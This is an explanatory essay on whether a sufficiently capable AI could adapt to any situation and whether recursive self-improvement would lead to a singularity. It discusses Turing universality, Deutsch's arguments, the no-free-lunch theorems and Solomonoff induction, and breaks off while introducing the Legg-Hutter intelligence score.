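# Whether a sufficiently capable AI would adapt to any situation, and what the idea of a singularity threshold assumes

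## The claim, its versions and the terms it uses

Two predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on different thresholds. The first is that a sufficiently capable AI system could adapt to any situation, however different from those its makers prepared it for. This depends on a generality threshold, past which a system can adapt to any kind of problem and not only to familiar kinds. The second is that a sufficiently capable system would speed up the development of better AI systems, which would speed it up further, so that progress kept accelerating without further human help. This runaway progress is popularly called the singularity, and it depends on a singularity threshold, past which each self-improvement leads to more. Writers often hold the two predictions together, and sometimes argue for them as if they were one.

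### Two claims, two thresholds

The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* states the adaptability claim unusually directly. It argues that any agent has to operate in a world too large to fit inside its mind, and that nobody can know in advance how the objects at the next level of that world will behave, whether they are particles, cells or governments. To cope, an agent must therefore be able to "adapt to anything, model anything". The essay holds that humans already can. It accepts that some systems are too complex for a human head, but treats this as a quantitative limit that pen and paper ease. It describes general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and says that a mind that has it quickly finds good ways to act in a new environment, "without needing a lot of trial-and-error".

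Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has defended a similar-sounding but much weaker claim. He was responding to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who rejects the notion of general intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can still, in theory, learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". LeCun then co-wrote a longer reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, in which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Both sides could be right, since a system might be able to learn anything in unlimited time but very little in a week. Much of the disagreement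 is over whether "general" should describe what a system could learn with unlimited resources or what it can learn with limited ones.

The runaway claim goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which quotes the passage, uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole loop of AI systems helping to make better AI systems, including the stage at which humans still do nearly all the work. It reserves "singularity" for the case where capability in the mathematical model passes every finite level before a fixed date. Its author doubts that anyone in the field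 expects the real process to get that far. The term is still commonly used more loosely; The Decoder reported that Hassabis sees humanity in the "foothills of the singularity".

Put as conditionals, the claims are these:

- If an AI system is capable enough, it can adapt to any situation.
- If an AI system is capable enough, its contribution to AI research makes progress run away without further human help.

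Neither the generality threshold nor the singularity threshold entails the other. A system that can adapt to anything can do AI research, but that doesn't settle how much the research would achieve. Each improvement might take more effort than the last, and progress would then slow however versatile the system was. The *Least Forgiving Take* essay firmly supports the generality threshold, yet it allows that a general AI might stall slightly above human capability. It also notes that humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after their brains had reached modern size.

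Runaway growth without adaptability is just as coherent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that in much of the recent modelling, the growing quantity is computational efficiency, so what explodes is the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. Suppose a system matches a human engineer at AI research but is poor at most other things. If its work keeps reducing the computing power each copy needs, the number of copies could soar while the range of things each can do stays the same. In practice, some of that labour would presumably go into making the systems more intelligent, which is why the paper treats the efficiency models as a lower bound. Crossing one threshold may therefore well lead to crossing the other, but the definitions do not guarantee it. Good's argument somewhat obscures this distinction because his machine surpasses humans at everything from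 the start, even though the argument relies only on its skill at designing machines.

### The basic terms

Most of the exact work on these questions uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. An *agent* is whatever chooses actions. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and receives signals from, which makes it the formal counterpart of a "situation". After each action the agent receives an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well things are going. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the reward is the dollar the coins are worth, or nothing if the guess is wrong. Always guessing one is the best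 plan if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased, as a player who keeps count of the results will discover.

A *policy* is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions. Because the history keeps growing, a fixed policy can behave differently on the ten-thousandth step than on the tenth, so learning is already part of the policy. A *learner* is an agent or program whose behaviour improves with data. The *value* of a policy is the total reward expected from it from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. For example, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42.

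The *training distribution* is the mix of examples or environments a system learned from before deployment, including how often each appeared. Legg and Hutter use chess to illustrate why it matters. If the rules of chess had changed, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer built to play under the normal rules, would have been useless until people reworked it.

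A function is *computable* if a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time, can work out its value. When that value is a real number, such as a probability, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) requires a program that can give lower and upper bounds as close together as desired. An environment can be random and still be computable. No program can predict a run of coin tosses, but a program can easily compute the probability of each outcome, which is all the definition requires.

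### What "any situation" and "adapt" might mean

The widest sensible reading of "any situation" is every computable environment. Legg and Hutter considered including every probability distribution of the right form, but rejected the idea because most of those have no finite description and too little structure for an agent to learn. The computable environments are still an enormous class. They include an example from Cohen and colleagues, a world that runs endlessly, gives no observations, and rewards the agent only when it correctly declares the number of the current time step to be prime or composite.

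A narrower reading covers only situations that could arise in our universe. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the assumption that connects this reading to the wider one, a strong form of the Church-Turing thesis which holds that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with random noise added. If this is true, everything that can happen to a machine is among the computable environments. Some computable environments might still be impossible, because a universe with limited matter and time could not run every program. If the assumption is false, some real situations fall outside the theorems. Nobody has proved the thesis, and Legg and Hutter knew of no evidence against it.

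The narrowest reading of the claim covers only what matters to people. Goldfeder and colleagues found that definitions of artificial general intelligence range in scope from "anything" to "anything important" to only the important things that humans can already do. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any human task and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They acknowledge that they leave "useful" undefined. The limits of this reading are unclear, but it is the one most people have in mind when they ask what AI will be able to do.

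"Adapt" also has more than one meaning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses the view that adapting means making the fullest use of limited knowledge and resources, which does not guarantee success. An AI that could adapt to anything in that sense might still fail at nearly everything, so the adaptability claim needs a reading of "adapt" that specifies an outcome. Three such readings are worth distinguishing.

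An agent may *avoid ruin*, meaning it never enters a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost reward. It may *perform well eventually*, which Lattimore and Hutter define in two ways. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best value available from the same point shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average in every environment of the class, which permits bad mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. Or the agent may *perform well in the time available*.

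As Lattimore and Hutter point out, the words "from the same point" mean that an agent that walks into a hell with no exit counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do there would be any better. An agent can therefore perform well eventually, in this sense, and still be totally ruined. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment, at least when the rule for discounting later rewards is computable. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent that explores partly at random and is strongly optimal in all computable probabilistic environments, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

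Which agent looks better can depend on how long they run. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and stays with it. Another explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 on every step. After 100 steps, the explorer has 36 points and the first agent has about 90. The explorer draws level at step 640 and leads from then on, so whether it adapted well depends on whether the run lasts that long.

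| | Avoid ruin | Perform well eventually | Perform well in the time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every computable environment** | Enters no trap in any world that a program could simulate, including worlds full of hidden traps | Approaches the best reward still attainable in every such world, however long that takes | Does well in every such world before that world's deadline |
| **Everything that could arise in our universe** | Survives every first encounter that physics allows | Masters any physical system, given unlimited trials | Masters any physical system before the chance to act has passed |
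| **Everything that matters to people** | Takes on any work people care about without an irreversible accident | Learns any such work, given enough practice | Learns any such work as fast as the work requires |

If the universe is computable, claims higher in the table are harder to sustain. The columns have no such order, because an agent that never acts may avoid ruin but achieve nothing, and one that eventually performs very well may have done a lot of damage first. Hassabis's statement belongs in the top row and the middle column, since it covers anything computable and allows enough time. The *Least Forgiving Take* essay refers to "any possible environment" and to little trial and error, which puts it in the top right-hand cell, the most demanding in the table. Goldfeder and colleagues measure adaptability by speed on useful tasks, so their position belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.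 An argument that supports one of these three positions may not support the other two.

### A power plant without a manual

Suppose a utility hands an AI system the controls of a power plant of unknown design, with no manual and no one to ask. The system's actions are operating the valves and switches, its observations are the gauge readings, and its reward is steady power to the town. The example fits this vocabulary because control engineers call whatever a controller acts on the "plant", and Legg and Hutter note that their framework matches the engineers' apart from the names. Whether the system "could adapt" to this plant involves four separate questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the others.

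The system can *represent* the plant if the plant's behaviour is computable and the system has enough memory. Some program then predicts every gauge reading from every setting, and the system could run that program. Arguments about Turing machines establish this kind of ability. It is a low bar, because a thick enough blank notebook could also hold the plant's missing manual, but someone would still have to write it.

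Cautious operation may not be enough for the system to *learn* how the plant works. Suppose that after a month, two models fit every reading, but opening valve seven past halfway relieves pressure in one and drains the coolant in the other. No one has opened the valve that far, so the readings can't show which model is right, and the system has to rely on assumptions about how such plants usually work. If its makers trained it on thousands of simulated plants, its assumptions come from that training distribution, and their reliability depends on how closely those plants resemble this one.

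Whether the system can learn how the plant works without destroying it depends partly on the plant. Opening the valve would immediately show which model is true, but if it is the coolant model, opening the valve would also destroy the plant. The system would then be doing as well as anyone can with a destroyed plant, which is enough for asymptotic optimality. A more capable system might find safer evidence, such as the width of a pipe or the response to a tiny nudge, but only if such evidence exists.

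Whether the AI can learn how the plant works in time depends on how many trials it needs and how long each one takes. Ten valves with ten settings each allow ten billion combinations, and trying one a minute would take about 19,000 years. Knowledge of physics greatly reduces the number worth trying, and most of what people mean by intelligence is the ability to narrow a search in this way. But intelligence can't shorten some delays. If the boiler takes an hour to respond to each change and the town needs power tonight, there is time for only a handful of trials. Runaway self-improvement would not allow more, because a system that thinks a thousand times faster could think more between trials but would still have to wait an hour for each response.

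## Universality: whether a machine that can compute anything can learn anything

Of the four questions about the power plant, the one about representation has the most secure answer: a machine with enough memory can represent anything computable. The best-known argument for unlimited adaptability starts from this ability and tries to derive the others from it:

1. One machine, with the right program, can do the work of any other computing machine.
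2. Such a machine can simulate any physical process if it has enough time and memory.
3. Human brains and large neural networks are approximately machines of this kind.
4. They can therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
5. A sufficiently capable AI could therefore adapt to any situation.

Alan Turing supplied the basis for the opening premise in 1936. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads one symbol, writes another, moves by one cell and changes its internal state, according to a fixed table of rules. Different tasks, such as adding and sorting, require machines with different tables. Turing showed how to write a table for a universal machine, which takes a description of any other Turing machine, together with that machine's input, and carries out its steps. The universal machine needs only a new description on its tape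 to do a new task. The Church-Turing thesis is that Turing machines can carry out every possible procedure of calculation. Nobody has proved it, but nobody has found a counterexample. Even a universal machine has limits, since Turing proved in the same paper that no program can always determine whether another program will ever print a given symbol.

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, extended the thesis from calculation to physics in 1985. His version, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, Deutsch argues from this principle that artificial general intelligence must be possible. He reasons that a brain is a physical object, so some program could emulate it in as much detail as desired, "provided it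 is given enough time and memory".

To store the general state of 300 particles that each have two basic states, an ordinary computer needs enough memory for 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A quantum computer could store the same state in about 300 qubits, which helps to explain why Deutsch framed the principle in terms of quantum computers. Quantum computers have limits too. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked whether a computer smaller than the universe could simulate all of it. Deutsch answered that it would lack the time and memory, and would also have to simulate itself. He regards this as a shortage of resources, not of computational ability, and thinks that people can see universality only once they separate the two.

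The premise about brains is plausible if the brain can use pencil and paper, because anyone with enough paper can follow the rules of a Turing machine by hand. Without the paper, a brain is a finite device, and so is a neural network. A device with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, and some computations need more. This is why Hassabis called brains and AI models "approximate" Turing machines. Goldfeder and colleagues think it is far from obvious that the brain is even approximately universal, but they are willing to grant it because their main objection is to the rest of the argument.

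### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's version of the argument is more careful than the numbered one because he doesn't think universal computation is enough. He told Patel that the argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

Deutsch holds that speed and memory are the only hardware limits on what a brain can think, and that technology can extend both. He was answering a suggestion by the astronomer Martin Rees that extraterrestrials might have concepts that people could never grasp, much as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied that if such a concept needs special hardware, that hardware can only be some kind of computer. An artificial device could therefore send the same signals to the rest of the brain, and a person fitted with it would have the concept.

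The software half concerns the ability to create explanations. Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* follows the philosopher Karl Popper in describing this ability as guessing and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch believes that anything with the ability has it in full, and Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". He argues for this at length in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Barnum's (2012) review of the book summarises him as arguing that every regularity in nature has an explanation, so problems are solvable, and people who fail to solve one have failed to acquire the knowledge they needed. A review at Fourmilab adds that where conjecture and criticism are not enough, people can build instruments, computers or even more intelligent descendants to finish the work.

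Deutsch supports the claim that this ability is all-or-nothing with what he calls the jump to universality. A writing system with a picture for each word needs a new picture for every new word, whereas an alphabet covers all the words of a language, including words nobody has coined yet. The alphabet's inventors may only have wanted fewer signs to learn. On this view, small improvements can suddenly give a system unlimited reach within its domain. In computing, the jump requires digital symbols, because small errors build up over a long calculation unless the machine can keep restoring each symbol to its exact value.

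But universality in one domain doesn't guarantee universality in the next. Every laptop is a universal computer within the limits of its memory, yet Deutsch denies that any existing program could explain anything. In a 2012 essay, he argued that the field had made no progress towards general intelligence in six decades. In 2019 he observed that chess programs had improved since Turing's first design of 1948 by increasingly limiting their search to promising moves, which he considers the opposite of what a general intelligence needs. Both judgments predate today's large language models, but he based them on the kind of program general intelligence would require, not on test scores. He expects general intelligence to come from a new idea in philosophy. Someone who cites him to support the view that AI will become universally adaptable as it becomes more capable is therefore using only the hardware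 half of his argument.

The software half also lacks a theorem. Turing could prove that one machine can imitate all the others because he had defined "machine" exactly, but nobody has defined "explanation" well enough to prove that one explainer can reach every explanation. Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his view. He defends it by arguing that calling a problem insoluble without saying why is a bad explanation, since one could say the same about any problem. It is reasonable to ask for a reason from someone who claims a problem is insoluble, but the lack of one doesn't show that the problem can be solved.

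As a counterexample, Patel cited a national literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they too could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except in cases of brain damage, but that they might first have to learn much of the surrounding culture, including its logic and mathematics. Even if he is right, this learning could take decades, and for anyone who has to act this year, missing software is as much of an obstacle as missing hardware.

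The other counterexample was a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Patel took this as a bounded form of creativity, so human creativity might also be bounded, only more widely. Deutsch attributed the cat's success to its genes. In his account, inherited programs also guide a wolf chasing a rabbit through a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before. But a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. If this is right, a system can handle many unfamiliar situations without being universal, and its success in them is poor evidence of universality.

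### Chess players and the invention of chess

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis disagreed in public over whether human intelligence is general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun had said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised, giving chess as an example. He argued that people play it badly because they can't search the tree of possible moves quickly enough or hold enough of it in memory. He also pointed out that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

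Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time for each move, doesn't play perfectly. But he found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could play so well, and that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

This argument is better than the one about Turing machines. Nothing in a hunter-gatherer's life resembled aircraft design, so people must be able to learn far more than the tasks evolution selected them for. The argument also relies on what real brains have done in a few thousand years, and it doesn't assume unlimited memory.

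Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting well in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the phrase, as being able to adapt to any computable task given the resources. They argue that people have neither. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better, the difficulty must lie more in human brains than in chess. Many animals can also do things people can't, such as echolocate. People judge their own generality mostly by tasks they have thought of, and those tend to be tasks they can do.

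The invention of chess is open to this reply, because people designed the game for people to play, so it was bound to suit human minds. The reply is weaker against the 747, because flight depends on how air behaves, which people didn't design.

How much the chess example proves also depends on whether the player is the brain alone or a person with tools. Suppose an engine examines 100 million positions before it chooses a move. Carlsen could follow the same program with pencil and paper, and at one position a minute he would reach the same move after about 190 years. In the Turing-machine sense he can play as well as the engine, but he would lose every game on time. With a laptop he could match it immediately, and people built both the laptop and the engine. LeCun's example works only if the brain has to play unaided, an assumption that Deutsch's argument must reject.

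Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every problem. In terms of energy, they argue that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This counts against a system that has to be good at everything at once, but Hassabis was defending one that can learn whichever task comes up, and it doesn't have to use any energy on the others.

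### From representing to learning

The universal approximation theorem often serves as evidence that neural networks can learn anything. The simplest version concerns a network that feeds weighted sums of its inputs to N units and then adds up the units' outputs, again with weights:

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, σ is a fixed curve, such as an S-shaped one, and the a's, b's and w's are the numbers that training adjusts. According to the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any margin of error above zero, there is some N and some choice of weights that keeps g within that margin of f everywhere in the region. George Cybenko proved this for S-shaped curves in 1989, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended it to almost any curve that isn't a polynomial.

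The theorem puts no limit on N, provides no method for finding the weights, and does not apply outside the region. It also assumes that f is known, whereas a learner has only a sample of f's values, and infinitely many continuous functions pass through any finite sample. This universality differs from that of a Turing machine, because a network of this kind has no memory and runs for a fixed number of steps. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, so this property does not by itself show that a system can adapt to anything.

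A network can represent any function with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output without learning anything. A designer can give the network one unit for each combination of inputs whose answer is yes, and set each unit's weights so that only its own combination switches it on. The output is yes whenever any unit is on. This network is just a lookup table, and the designer must already know every answer in it.

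With 40 inputs, the table has 2^40 entries, or about 1.1 trillion. If the function is arbitrary, as if a separate coin toss had decided each answer, the entries a learner has observed give it no information about the others. After a trillion observations, it would still have to guess the remaining 99.5 billion answers and would get about half of them wrong. To learn the function, it has to observe every entry, which would take about 35,000 years at one per second, or just under 13 days at a million per second. With 300 inputs, fewer than the pixels in an 18-by-18 icon, the table has about 2 × 10^90 entries, or some 20 billion for every atom in the observable universe. A machine that had made 10^18 observations a second since the Big Bang would have observed only about 4 × 10^35 of them.

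All these functions are computable, because a program can contain a function's whole table, but hardly any have a much shorter program. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the functions can have a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. This supports the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, and the same argument applies to any AI.

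But almost nobody needs to learn an arbitrary table. A standard machine learning exercise is to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images, yet networks learn to read the digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy from 60,000 examples. This works because handwriting is regular, so changing a few pixels rarely turns a 3 into an 8. The number of possible functions is therefore a good reason to doubt that a physical system could learn every computable function, but it gives little reason to doubt that the system could learn most of what people will ask of it.

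The literal claim would be false even with unlimited resources. Suppose a learner sees a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to predict the next. If the learner is a program, someone can write a second program that runs the learner on the string so far and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The string is computable, since a program generates it, yet the learner gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Another learner could predict this string perfectly, but the same method produces a string that that learner always gets wrong. E. Mark Gold showed in the 1960s that, similarly, no program can learn from examples to identify every computable function. Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed an agent that eventually does well in every computable environment, but it is not a counterexample, because no computer could run it exactly.

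So for every computable string there is a program that predicts it, but no single program predicts them all. Hassabis wrote that the "architecture" of a general system can learn anything computable. If he meant that the architecture could host a suitable learner for each task, the argument about strings doesn't refute his claim, but someone or something has to choose the learner. If he meant that one learner can master every task, the claim is false. In practice the difference may be small, because a string that defeats a learner has to be built around that learner's own program. There is no obvious reason for such strings to arise naturally, though an opponent with a copy of the learner might build one.

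### What "enough time, memory and data" leaves open

If resources are unlimited, very simple systems pass the test. A program that records every observation and looks up the answer can learn any of the finite tables above, and no AI will do better in the end. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with four internal states and six symbols. If universality gave a system unlimited adaptability, this machine would have had it, and so would every home computer of the 1980s. The argument therefore can't show that adaptability appears at a certain level of capability. More capable systems mostly need less time, memory and data, and that difference disappears when every system is "given enough" of them.

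Some tasks remain out of reach even for a system that understands them completely. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The method takes a few lines to write down, but with 64 discs it requires 2^64 − 1 moves, which at one per second would take about 585 billion years. Deutsch likewise conceded to Patel that some instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer to solve than the age of the universe. Goldfeder and colleagues add that many planning problems become intractable in the worst case. They conclude only that there is no reason to expect planning to take little computation across arbitrary environments, not that it is impossible in practice.

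Deutsch replies that no particular limit of this kind has to be permanent. People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying, and in his view any hardware that makes an AI faster or gives it more memory can do the same for a person. Patel doubted that human brains could expand so easily. Using such aids also doesn't guarantee understanding. A child who can follow instructions could carry out every step of a quantum mechanics calculation in a notebook without knowing what any of it was about. Deutsch's artificial device avoids this problem because it exchanges signals with the brain and becomes part of the thinker. But this shows only that a person could become something that understands, not that the person already can. This is less of a problem for AI systems, since engineers can build in the additional memory from the start.

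No amount of hardware can supply missing data. Deutsch's two limits are speed and memory, and Hassabis mentioned data only in brackets, but in the power plant the limit is the available observations. Two models fit every reading so far, and a computer of any size would have the same readings to work with.

Deutsch would probably object that this gives data too large a role. Following Popper, he holds that people guess theories and use evidence only to test them. Barnum finds this deeply problematic if it means that evidence can never make a general law more probable, and an operator deciding whether to open valve seven needs to know which model is more probable. Still, Deutsch is right that a good guess can make most observations unnecessary. Suppose the function with 40 inputs gives the answer yes when an odd number of certain inputs are on. A learner that guesses the form of this rule can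 find out which inputs matter in 40 trials by switching on one input at a time. With 300 inputs, it needs 300 trials instead of 2 × 10^90.

Universality doesn't ensure that anyone will make the right guess. Deutsch told Patel that unlimited horizons are no guarantee of getting anywhere, and his 2019 essay describes hundreds of thousands of years in which people could think but made almost no progress, which he attributes to cultures that suppressed new ideas. The 40 trials couldn't confirm the guess either, because an astronomical number of other functions give the same 40 answers but differ from the rule on at least one other input. A learner that stops after 40 trials is therefore assuming something about the kind of rule its world contains.

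## Generality: why every learner depends on assumptions about its world

When many rules fit the same 40 trials equally well, the trials give a learner no reason to choose one over another. It chooses according to its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some of these explanations over others. A bias that helps in one environment can mislead in another. This is a problem for generality, the breadth of environments in which a system does well or can learn to do well, because a fully general learner would need a bias that suits every environment it might meet.

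### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert published the best-known theorem on this subject in 1996. It concerns all functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of labels. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the label of an input it has not seen. If all these functions are weighted equally, every learning method, including random guessing, has the same average error rate on unseen inputs. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search, in which a method tests candidates one at a time to find high values. If all functions from candidates to values are weighted equally, all methods that never repeat a test have the same average performance after any given number of tests.

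The theorem about learning depends on the uniform average and on the restriction to unseen inputs. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) omits the restriction, which makes the theorem false, because a learner that remembers the labels it has seen makes fewer errors on those inputs than one that ignores them.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Three points are each labeled yes or no, so there are eight possible functions from points to labels. The learner gets the labels of the first two points and predicts the third. The functions form four pairs, and the two functions in each pair agree on the first two points but differ on the third. The learner gets the same data from both, so it makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. It is therefore right for four of the eight functions, whatever rule it uses.

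Now suppose that the world never produces the two alternating functions.

| Labels of the three points | Guess "same as the neighbour" | Guess "always yes" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | wrong |
| yes, no, yes (excluded) | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | right |
| no, yes, no (excluded) | wrong | wrong |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
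| no, no, no | right | wrong |

"Same as the neighbour" is right for four of the remaining six functions, "always yes" for three, and "opposite of the neighbour" for only two. The neighbour rule is right for the same four functions as before, and has an advantage only because the exclusion removed two functions it got wrong. A learner that relies on this rule assumes that labels don't alternate, and it can't check that assumption from the two labels it has seen.

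*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a general count of the functions that fit a learner's data. With n possible inputs, k labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these functions assign it a given label, so each label gets the same share of the functions, 1/k.

Learning a good bias from experience, as people seem to do, is itself a learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to it. Even if every past problem had revealed its whole function, the next problem's function could still be anything. They illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each with a fixed response to each of 19 possible inputs. One input arrives each day, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. After three days, all the survivors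 give the right response to three inputs. If every possible creature was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of these survivors will get through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection produces better results only if simple creatures were more common than others at the start.

Even an AI system that has trained on millions of problems depends on assumptions about its world. Training can refine those assumptions, but the system must have started with some. If crossing the generality threshold meant no longer needing assumptions, no system could cross it.

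### Why the uniform average is the wrong average

The usual reply to the theorems is that the mathematics is correct but the average shouldn't give every function equal weight. Equal weighting assumes the world is as random as a series of coin tosses, from which nobody could learn anything, yet people clearly do learn. A preference for simple regularities hurts a learner only in worlds that look regular for a while and then stop being regular. If such worlds are rare, the preference helps overall.

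Goldfeder and colleagues argue instead that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, so specialised systems will beat general ones. The premise is right, but the conclusion depends on how much the target problems have in common. If most of the problems people care about share some structure, a single bias towards that structure could work for all of them, and the theorems don't rule this out.

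Image recognition is some evidence that this can happen. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions about images greatly outperformed earlier systems that relied on hand-designed features. Since he wrote, architectures with even weaker assumptions have largely replaced those networks. A more specialized system can still do better when data or computing power is scarce.

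"Simple" is harder to define. Suppose an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, possibly the same one. A learner has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Almost everyone would guess 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But if the numbers wrap round after 18, like the hours on a clock, f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it gives 9.

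Ebtekar and colleagues, who devised the example, point out that standard learning theory does not settle which rule to choose. Under that theory, a learner should choose from a small family of functions, to reduce the risk of fitting the data by accident. But the straight lines and the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the rival rule, each make up a family of 361 functions. Preferring polynomials of low degree would favour the straight line, but it would fail badly in a world that rounds every number down to the nearest ten, even though rounding down is also a simple rule.

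### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a definition of simplicity that does not depend on any family of formulas. An explanation of some data is a program that prints the data, and a simpler explanation is a shorter program. He gave a sequence x the prior probability

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. The weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one. The probability that the next symbol is a is then P(xa)/P(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print a next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this as a union of Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, with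 Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 35 bits long and prints only ones from here on. The shorter program has 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer, so the method predicts a 0 with a probability of about 99.997 per cent. If a 1 appears instead, it rules out the shorter program, and the longer one gets all the weight.

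If some program of K bits generates the sequence, a predictor that uses this method and always picks the more probable digit makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence runs. The programs' total weight starts at no more than one. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because the predictor picked the digit with more weight behind it. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, so the remaining weight can't fall below 2^(−K), the level that K halvings reach. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this bound to argue that prediction works whichever machine runs the programs.

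The guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it ensures fast learning only when a short program can produce the data. If a 200-bit program does, Solomonoff's method makes at most 200 mistakes. But the shortest program for an arbitrary table of a trillion yes/no entries usually has about a trillion bits, so the guarantee allows about as many mistakes as there are entries.

A universal predictor also has to be incomputable, because no program can predict every computable string. Solomonoff's predictor sums over programs, but some of them run forever without printing another symbol, and no procedure can identify all of these. A computer can approximate the sum by running more programs for longer, and its predictions approach the ideal ones. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one, and that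 anyone who wants a prediction has to stop at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and the universal guarantee no longer applies.

### A score for intelligence across all environments

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to turn the informal idea of succeeding in a wide range of environments into a number. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

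The sum runs over every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward policy π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every environment has a positive weight, which is larger for simpler environments.

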